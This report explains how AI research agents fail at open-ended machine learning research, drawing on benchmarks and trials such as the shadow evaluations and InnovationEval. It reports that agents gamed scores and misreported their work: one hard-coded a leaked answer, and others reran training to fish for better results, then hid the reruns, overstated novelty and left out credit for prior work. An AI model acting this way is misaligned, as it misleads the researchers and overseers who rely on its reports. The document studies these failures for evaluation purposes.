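# Where AI agents fail on open-ended machine learning research tasks

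## What a research agent is and how its research is tested

A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read papers, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little or no human help. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code.) Much of the work on such agents concerns machine learning itself, the study of programs that learn from data. This is a practical choice, according to *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), because experiments are quick and fairly cheap and researchers already share standard ways of evaluating them. A larger reason is that many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research. Whether they can depends partly on how well they handle research questions that have no ready-made measure of success.

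### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back, so the model can use the result to choose its next step. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call. The 800 research runs collected in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took an average of about 92 steps each.

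The model only writes text. The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is everything that turns that text into research: the tools, the memory files, any search procedure, any helper agents, and the rules for when to stop. Stop rules vary. In Bolin's loop, the run ends when the model stops calling tools. In *ResearchGym*, by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), a run ends when the agent submits its work or the budget runs out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, built one scaffold that sends the agent back to work if it stops with time and money left. So when a project ends too early, the fault may lie with the model for stopping or with the scaffold for allowing it to stop.

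Every pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's own output counts towards it. Models start to have trouble well before the window is full. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) notes that tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate, and that models recall details less accurately as the text grows, an effect known as context rot.

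The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier parts of a run with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops old tool output, and continues from the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance shows only later. For example, an agent might note in hour two that its comparison run used half the data, and have no record of this by hour twenty. Scaffolds also let the agent keep notes in a file outside the window, or hand a job to a helper agent that starts with an empty window and returns a short summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Either method can also lose details, because it keeps only what a model chose to write down.

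### One small project, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a small language model. The schedule sets how large a correction the training program makes to the model at each step.

The agent should first read to find out who has tried similar schedules, and on what models. It may search too little, cite papers that do not exist, or find the decisive paper and then ignore it when designing the experiment. Next it needs a hypothesis, for example that the new schedule gives lower error on unseen text after the same amount of training. The agent can settle on one explanation without considering others, such as that any gain comes from a higher average learning rate rather than the shape of the schedule. It can also word the hypothesis so loosely that no result would count against it.

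A fair experiment trains the same model on the same data several times under the old schedule and several times under the new one. Repeats are needed because random starting conditions make even identical setups produce slightly different results, a variation researchers call seed noise. An agent may leave out the old schedule, tune only the new one, or change the data at the same time. If it runs each schedule only once, the experiment is underpowered, meaning it is too small to tell a real effect from noise.

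The agent then writes the code, which may not do what the plan says. For example, the new schedule could sit in a file that the training script never loads. During the runs, jobs crash or hang, and Garikaparthi and colleagues several times found agents waiting on jobs that had already failed. In the analysis, an agent may mistake a side effect for a finding, for instance by crediting the new schedule with a gain that came from a longer run. In the write-up, it can turn a gain on one small model into a claim about language models in general and omit the run in which the new schedule did worse.

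Fei and colleagues give the most detailed count of how often such failures happen. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and ran each with eight pairings of model and scaffold. Experts read complete runs, including their logs, code and data files, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge (a language model used to score or review research) then labelled all 800 runs, also with access to the files. The table lists some of the most common patterns, matched to the stages of the small project.

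| Stage | Failure pattern | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search for earlier work is too thin | 54.9% |
| Reading | What the agent read never reaches the design | 33.9% |
| Hypothesis | Conditions for disproof are out of reach | 44.6% |
| Design | Experiment does not test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Design | An easier measure replaces the one the task needs | 68.1% |
| Code | Code departs from the method in the report | 72.1% |
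| Runs | The check is one that could not have failed | 69.0% |
| Analysis | Conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| Write-up | Overclaiming, with negative results concealed | 78.1% |
| Self-review | Agent finds a serious flaw and keeps its conclusion | 82.5% |

These shares count every run in which the judge found the pattern at all, so they are a poor measure of how much damage each failure did. The judge agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Most of the tasks are also outside machine learning proper.

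The table omits crashes and other engineering faults because they account for only 7.9% of the 12,712 labels. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern in *FIRE-Bench*, where errors in planning and drawing conclusions outweighed errors in writing and running code. Garikaparthi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view in *ResearchGym*. Even when they gave agents a short description of the idea behind a published method, the agents scored below the older methods they were meant to beat, which suggested that carrying out an idea was harder for them than finding one. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. The *FIRE-Bench* questions are about how existing models behave, and answering them takes little new code. *ResearchGym* tasks require a new method that beats a strong published one, so an agent gets no credit for a correct idea until it has a complicated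 program working.

Failures are also hard to sort by stage, both for people studying the agent and for the agent itself, which will spend its time repairing the wrong stage if it guesses wrong. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a flat learning curve can come from a weak hypothesis, an unsuitable evaluation or a defect in the code. For example, if the new schedule shows no gain, the schedule may be useless, the test may be too small to show its effect, or the script may never have turned it on.

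### The same project with and without a fixed measure

The researcher could take many of these decisions away from the agent by choosing in advance one number to improve. The project would then be a verifiable task, meaning that a program can score the result against a fixed measure such as test accuracy or training time. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, works almost exactly this way. According to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits the training code of a small model, trains it for five minutes, and checks its score on held-out text, where lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it otherwise. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

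The agent in such a loop never has to decide what would count as an answer, but it can still mistake noise for improvement. Suppose a hundred changes have no effect, and the scores differ only through seed noise. Counting the starting run as the first, the nth run has a one in n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of changes the loop keeps is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. Rerunning each kept change with new random seeds would expose most of these false improvements, but the basic loop has no such step.

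The open-ended version of the question is whether the new schedule helps small models, and perhaps why. In an open-ended task, the agent must decide for itself what to test and what would count as an answer. It has to choose the models, the data, the number of repeats, how much to tune the old schedule, and how large a gain is worth reporting. Its environment gives no signal that it is getting closer to an answer. Seventy of the hundred tasks in the study by Fei and colleagues are open-ended.

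Some tests fall in between. *ResearchGym* takes recent award-winning papers and removes their methods but keeps their data and scoring programs, so the agent may try any approach and a program can still grade the result. It leaves out theory and analysis papers because judging those takes experts. *FIRE-Bench* is more open-ended. It gives the agent a question that a published paper has already answered, but withholds the experimental design and the conclusion. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long text. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the passage comes at the start or the end. A language model then splits the agent's conclusions into individual claims and compares them with the published ones. This makes it possible to grade answers to open questions, but limits the test to questions that somebody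 has already settled.

### Three ways of grading

Scoring research with a program takes little effort and is repeatable, and everyone who runs the program on the same work gets the same score. But the program measures only what somebody managed to put into a formula beforehand, and bad research can score well. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, the task was to train a model that learns from examples how to solve a family of equations. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution to one of those equations. The agent never opened the training data and submitted a program that printed that solution, achieving an error near zero. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. It could not be detected from the score alone. A low score is not very informative either, because it doesn't show which stage of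 the research went wrong.

Blind peer review can assess open-ended work. The developers send an AI-written paper to a conference or workshop, where reviewers judge it without knowing who wrote it. But conference review is noisy even for human papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Generating papers is also cheap, and developers don't have to disclose rejections. If each paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, a system that submitted twenty would get at least one accepted about 88% of the time.

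Reviewers who read only the paper also struggle to catch the failures that matter most here. In the small project, they could not tell from the sentence "we trained each model five times" whether the log shows five runs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues that tested audits for hidden flaws in AI-produced research. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits also used the files that the work had left behind.

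The remaining option is to ask experts who know the question. Kirgis and colleagues do this in "shadow evaluations", where researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question behind their own unpublished paper. These graders have spent months on the problem and know which shortcuts are tempting, and the agent cannot look up the answer because their paper is unpublished. But they also know that a machine wrote the paper they are grading, and they may prefer the approach they took themselves. The grading takes days of expert time, so the study covers only two research questions, and the choice of questions could sway the outcome. An AI judge is far cheaper than a human expert and can grade hundreds of papers, provided its verdicts are reliable.

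All of these methods were in use between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, MLAgentBench gave agents machine learning experiments and scored the results with a program, CORE-Bench had agents reproduce published studies, and Sakana AI's AI Scientist produced whole papers that a language model reviewed. Tests in 2025 included MLE-Bench, built on public data-science competitions, and RE-Bench, which compared agents with human experts on research engineering. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) drew 201 open-ended tasks from conference workshops and used AI judges to grade each stage from idea to paper. Papers by two 2025 systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi, went to blind peer review. In January 2026, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* described four attempts at autonomous research. *ResearchGym* and *FIRE-Bench* followed in February, and autoresearch in March. The 800 runs of Fei and colleagues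 and the shadow evaluations followed in August.

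## Two trials in which agents ran a whole research project

Two trials in 2026 gave agents a whole research project, days to work on it and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In August, Kirgis and colleagues published their shadow evaluations, graded by the researchers who wrote the original papers. In October, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published early results from InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The agents failed in both trials, but in slightly different ways.

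### The questions and the budget

Both questions in the shadow evaluations came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that a language model shows, such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to test whether a trait affected behaviour that the agent had not directly trained.

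The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without retraining. If the new rows come from a different population, such as patients at another hospital, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to exploit something particular to models of this type, so the agent could not simply reuse an existing general-purpose alarm.

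The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting GPUs (processors used to train models) and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies, where it could start helper agents, keep a research log, and check its remaining time and money at any moment. One helper saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a NeurIPS referee would. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

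This setup already included corrections for earlier failures. In pilot runs without reasoning (the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers), agents skimmed the literature, settled on an approach too soon and submitted unreadable papers days before the deadline. Kirgis and colleagues therefore turned up the reasoning and told the agents not to start writing before hour 48 unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough.

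### How the two runs went

The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but spent only 5. It had meant to compare three methods, but ignored the other two after the first gave some basic positive results in a quick test. It aimed to show that a trained trait carries over to untrained behaviour. When an early test showed no such effect, the agent made the null result its main finding and spent heavily on showing that it held for several sizes of one model family and for a second family.

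Its reviewing helper then gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments that the helper demanded, and one of them, a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. The agent eventually reported that the paper was complete, though it graded the paper below a weak accept. Kirgis and colleagues then extended their 120-hour deadline by a sixth day. The agent spent nine hours of that day testing a new method, which failed. It logged the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its model budget.

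The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Instead of trying a seventh, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. The paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject".

Much of the agent's work in those days was careful. It traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing system folder. When a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. But all this careful work went toward a conclusion the agent had reached on the first day. It submitted its final draft with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent.

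### The grades

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original personas paper, gave the agent's version a score of 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject).

Nguyen objected most to the reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also recommended an alarm that used only the model's predictions. This alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, but on real data its AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. (AUROC measures how well an alarm separates harmful changes from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The description was also so unclear that Nguyen could read the method either as identical to an earlier one or as a fraction of a different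 earlier one.

Africa thought the choice of traits, measures and data looked like an afterthought. The agent had picked five traits by hand, and its results did not extend to a set of ten. To test whether a model had become more formal, for example, it mainly calculated the share of words that appeared on a list of formal words. Because it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, a rise in that share was weak evidence of control over the persona. Even the sound part of the paper gave little reason to use the method, since with equal capacity, changing the weights worked no better than the existing technique of adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs.

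NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran onto a tenth page and the limit is nine. The personas paper had no graphs of its results in the main text, whereas the original had 15 figures. It cited 16 works, compared with the original's 52.

Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and recognised their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the TabPFN agent rejected do not work, so the agent was right to reject them. Africa considered one finding significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

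The agents were even better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem they met except one bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers patched. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents did the opposite, giving up attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

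### Five failures and a dispute over their name

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failures:

- **Poor judgement about what publishable research requires.** The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the outcomes as settled.
- **Uncreative responses to problems in the design.** When reviews attacked the basis of an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed the claim, and did not build a better experiment.
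- **Ineffective backtracking.** They reran individual experiments but never restarted the project, although they could have handed it to a fresh helper with no memory of the failed approaches.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** One agent declared the work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- **Instruction drift**, meaning that an agent follows its instructions less and less as a run goes on. The agents acknowledged the rule on exploration time early and later ignored it, broke the length limits, and in one run never used the paid review they had been told to get.

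These failures made one another worse. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis. Small, weak experiments can easily miss real effects, so the agents abandoned their best ideas first. An agent that keeps working down its list like this will end up with its least interesting idea. Restarting might have rescued the project, but neither agent restarted. The reviews could have prompted them to, since the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One outside tool rated early drafts more leniently, and both agents gave its ratings too much weight.

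The study's coauthors disagree about what to call the second failure. The core team of five calls it a lack of creative problem-solving. Other coauthors see faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", holding on to an early conclusion after the evidence has turned against it. Other suggestions are myopia and functional fixedness, the inability to see a new use for a familiar thing. The core team kept its term because it describes what the task demanded, whereas the other terms are proposed mechanisms for the failure. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, Sayash Kapoor of the core team thinks the system lacked originality overall, but several coauthors disagree and are more optimistic about the technology.

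The name matters because the two diagnoses call for different remedies. A fresh agent that knows nothing of the earlier attempts should do better if the problem is lock-in, but will get stuck in the same place if the problem is a shortage of ideas. The logs don't show which is right, because the agents almost never used fresh helpers to start again. The experts approved of the first hypotheses, which is evidence against a general shortage of ideas. But proposing a sensible first idea is probably easier than finding a way forward after it fails, which the agents were weak at.

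### What the coauthors had predicted

Before anyone shared results, twelve coauthors answered a survey about how the runs would go. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven thought that if the agents fell short, it would be for lack of creativity and judgement.

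They also predicted particular events. One person skipped the open-ended question about failures, so most of the counts below are out of eleven.

| Event | Coauthors who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes, in both runs |
| A loop of errors the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | No evidence in the logs |
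| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes, in both papers |
| Invented results | 6 of 11 | Only by helper agents; none reached the final drafts |
| Misreporting of an experiment | 4 of 11 | None in the final drafts |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty, and roughly right about the agents' judgement. They also gave a median chance of 60% that the agents would fail to produce an acceptable paper but still either answer the question in a novel and defensible way or impress the reviewer. Whether the agents did so is unclear. The reviewers liked a few minor findings, but neither agent answered its question.

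### The rerun with another model

OpenClaw might have limited Opus 4.8's performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The outer loop sent the agent back to work when it stopped early, and also gave it a review of its paper from another copy of the model.

This agent, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a promising one. A few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper, enough for only a couple of drafts. Again the experiments were underpowered and the paper contributed nothing new. The agent did improve on the earlier run in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real change in population. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

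The rerun makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures. However, Cong Lu, a co-creator of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, told *Nature* that a more restrictive scaffold would easily have fixed some of them.

### How much weight the shadow evaluations can bear

Both of the study's questions called for experiments at the level of a leading conference, and agents might do better on incremental work. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had ties to the study. Africa and Nguyen coauthored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, also cowrote the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence.

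These biases probably had little effect on the verdicts. A paper that breaks the page limit and claims something is impossible based on a few failed attempts would do poorly with any competent reviewer. Bias could more easily have affected the choice of questions and the reading of the logs. Reading the logs required judging whether an agent gave up too early or was right to stop. The team has released the expert reviews so others can check them.

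Two features of the setup may have made the agents look worse. The task required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative claim. The OpenClaw bug also forced the scaffold to reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personas run, and the agent lost its accumulated context each time. Both runs failed in the same ways despite the different number of resets, so the bug was probably not the main cause. Lack of time was not the cause either, because the agents left much of their budgets unused.

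### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a post-training method, a way of improving a language model after its initial training on text. The method has to beat a strong existing baseline, and the agent must decide what to try and which experiments to run. The evaluators compare the agent's gain over the baseline with the published gain that human researchers achieved using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), so the score does not depend on an expert's opinion of a paper. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's method that scored 53 would have achieved 30% of SDPO's gain.

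SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), is a method for training models on problems that a program can check, such as coding exercises. Usually, the model writes a full answer and receives a single number for it, typically pass or fail, which doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message that explains the fault. SDPO gives the model this message and has it reassess its answer, which changes its word predictions at each point. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards the revised ones, so it gets detailed corrections throughout the answer without needing a stronger model as its teacher.

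Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's brought a small one, apparently by copying older methods it had access to, and on a generous reading this was 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method also made training much slower, so comparing methods after the same number of steps favors it, because a faster method could complete more steps in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, its improvement was 15% of SDPO's.

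Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also explained the supposedly new methods in detail, although the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

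This differs clearly from the shadow evaluations, and the models alone do not explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol was used in both trials. It reported an honest negative result on the TabPFN question but inflated its score in InnovationEval. With one run of each, this could be chance, but the tasks also rewarded different things. The TabPFN agent could write up a failure as a negative-results paper, while the InnovationEval agent got no credit for a failure and could raise its score without any new idea.

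### When the models knew the answer

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Tests of these models could not show whether AI can discover the method, but they could show whether an agent that already knows a good idea can make it work.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the highest of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Fable 5 and the models that had probably memorised the method all scored lower than the original.

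Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, alongside having them. The agents in the shadow evaluations managed all the engineering, in that they got their experiments to run. Carrying out SDPO is harder because it also has to raise the score. If the first attempt doesn't, the agent must work out whether the idea, the code or the settings are to blame. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after negative experiments. SDPO does work, so the fault was most likely in the implementation or the settings, and the agent should have looked for it.

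InnovationEval so far covers only one discovery, and a successful one. Most human attempts to invent a training method don't produce anything as good as SDPO, and nobody has measured how a human team would do with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. An agent could therefore fall short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher. Fable 5's result is also hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why they could not test it. If those limits applied in InnovationEval, they may explain part of Fable 5's failure, but they cannot explain Sol's.

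The results also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that a newer model, Opus 5.5, beat human experts at designing experiments for a fixed research problem.

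## Choosing which experiments to run

A research agent has to divide a limited number of runs between improving an approach that already works and trying different ones. Agents often keep adjusting the first approach that works and leave the others untested. This failure is called narrow local search, after local search in optimisation, which looks only at solutions close to the current one.

### When tuning stops paying

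Suppose an agent has enough compute for 20 runs. Approach A gains 2 points on the first run, and each further run adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain approaches a limit of 4 points. The agent could also test five alternatives, each of which takes three runs and has a 20% chance of gaining 10 points.

If the agent spends all 20 runs on A, it ends with almost exactly 4 points. If it stops after 5 runs, it has 3.875 points and enough runs left to test every alternative. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so keeping the best result gives an average of 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 3.875, or about 8 points. Because the last 15 runs on A add only an eighth of a point, testing the alternatives lowers the average only if each one's chance of success is below about 0.4%.

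With a small budget, though, tuning can be the right choice. Using all four runs to tune A gives 3.75 points, while one run on A and three on an alternative give 3.6 on average. So persistence alone doesn't show whether an agent is searching too narrowly.

The alternatives also have to be really different from one another. If all five depend on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the average falls from 8 points to 5.1.

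Agents often list good ideas and then never test them, so narrow local search doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lacks ideas. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the personas agent planned to compare three methods but ignored two of them. Still, the two problems can be hard to separate, because the ideas on an agent's list may turn out to be versions of the same one.

### Patching the first thing that runs

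Garikaparthi and colleagues found both problems in *ResearchGym*, a benchmark where an agent has to replace the method removed from a published paper. It has five tasks, divided into 39 sub-tasks that mostly test the same method on different data. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest supplied method in 1 of 15 attempts and produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

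Once the agents had found an approach that ran, they tended to keep patching it. They gave their methods different names, but within each task the methods were nearly interchangeable. In one task, a model had to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs, and in every one the agent added small trainable modules to the model and penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for the old categories. Another task involved splitting materials-science text into units. The original paper's method was to collect thousands of documents and train a model on them, but the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to look for other approaches in the literature, but they rarely did, and they often followed the methods already in the supplied code.

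When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agents didn't broaden their search. They spent the extra time and money mostly on retries, and their results didn't improve.

Running several experiments at once didn't help either. One agent used a tool for launching background jobs to start three training runs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed the runs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Its final score was zero. Agents with this tool completed only 11.2% of sub-tasks, though this figure comes from a small number of runs. They lost track of what they had tried, what had failed and what was still open, and testing several approaches requires more of this record-keeping than tuning one.

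The one run that beat the supplied method also beat the published solution. The task was to identify which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. On one measure, the agent scored 0.589 and the published solution 0.463. On the other, the agent scored 0.525 and the published solution 0.602, so the agent's average lead across the two measures was only about 7%. The agent started with a strong hypothesis, made targeted changes and tracked the results. Its search was also fairly local, but it had a good starting point and the task suited gradual improvement.

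A wider search would not have fixed everything. Agents in *ResearchGym* fell short even with a hint about the published method. Similarly, in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the older GPT-4o's results did not consistently improve when it received ideas from leading papers and successful competitors. In the example with 20 runs, poor engineering would lower each alternative's 20% chance of success, but that chance would have to fall very far before tuning A became the better plan.

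### Whether more varied ideas help

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested the value of variety directly by analysing 11,000 runs on the data-science competitions in MLE-bench. It measured how widely an agent spread the first few ideas in each run (at most five) across different types of model, using Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use type i. An agent that always picks the same type scores 0, and one that divides its choices evenly among four types scores 2.

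Agents with more varied ideas, as measured by entropy, tended to win more medals. This could be because stronger models also have more varied ideas, so the researchers changed the prompt to request similar ideas and ran the agents on 22 competitions, ten times each. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search procedure and 8.4 with another.

This is good evidence that variety matters, but the changed prompt also left out an instruction to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, which may explain part of the fall. The experiment reduced variety below its usual level, so it doesn't show that raising variety above that level would help.

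Agents that explored more broadly did better in the first version of *FML-bench* (2025), which covered eight research problems, but not in the second, which has 18 tasks. For the second version, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for 100 steps at a time, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so that the agents differed mainly in how they chose their next experiment. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried, relative to the length of its run, had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the original code in a few consistent directions, but these correlations were also weak.

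The Meta result may still be right, because the two studies measured different things. Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the opening ideas, while Zou and colleagues looked at every version of the code in a run. Varied opening ideas could help even if constant switching later does not.

Zou and colleagues suggest that exploring many solutions is more useful when small changes rarely help. Karpathy's autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the score improves, gained an average of 0.192 on their scale. AI Scientist-v2, which keeps many partial solutions and can return to any of them, gained 0.193. But autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often worked and sixth on tasks where most changes failed. The researchers then built an agent that starts like autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls, and it gained 0.208, more than any of the others.

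The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into these two groups after seeing the results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which used the same benchmark, found that the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

### Autoresearch against older search programs

Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days. That many experiments can still test very few different ideas, especially if most of them adjust hyperparameters, the settings given to a training program, such as the learning rate. Programs that search for good hyperparameters existed long before language-model agents.

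*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with classical algorithms on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three repeats. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. All started from a score of about 0.991, where lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
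|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical search program | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Classical program combined with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than choosing them at random. It changed them very little between trials, moving an average distance of 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE, which uses past results to estimate where good settings lie. Random search took far larger steps (1.382), but 56% of its trials ran out of memory, compared with 1% of the agent's. The agent's small steps avoided these failures but kept it close to where it had started. However, its model was fairly small and ran with reasoning turned off.

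The difference between Opus 4.6 and the best classical program was 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between repeats. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 did not close the gap, but a tie is the fairer reading. The combined method did best. In this method, a classical program proposed every trial, and on 30% of trials the language model was shown the program's internal records and could override the proposal. Its success suggests that the two complement each other, with the model contributing knowledge about training and the program accurately tracking what earlier trials had shown.

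### Tuning a method or inventing one

Good settings are often not enough, because a researcher may need a method that nobody has tried. In each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must improve one component of a machine learning system, such as the optimiser, the rule that updates the model's weights. The benchmark locks most other parts, limits the model's size, and tests each new method under several conditions, so an agent can't do well by training a bigger model or fitting one dataset.

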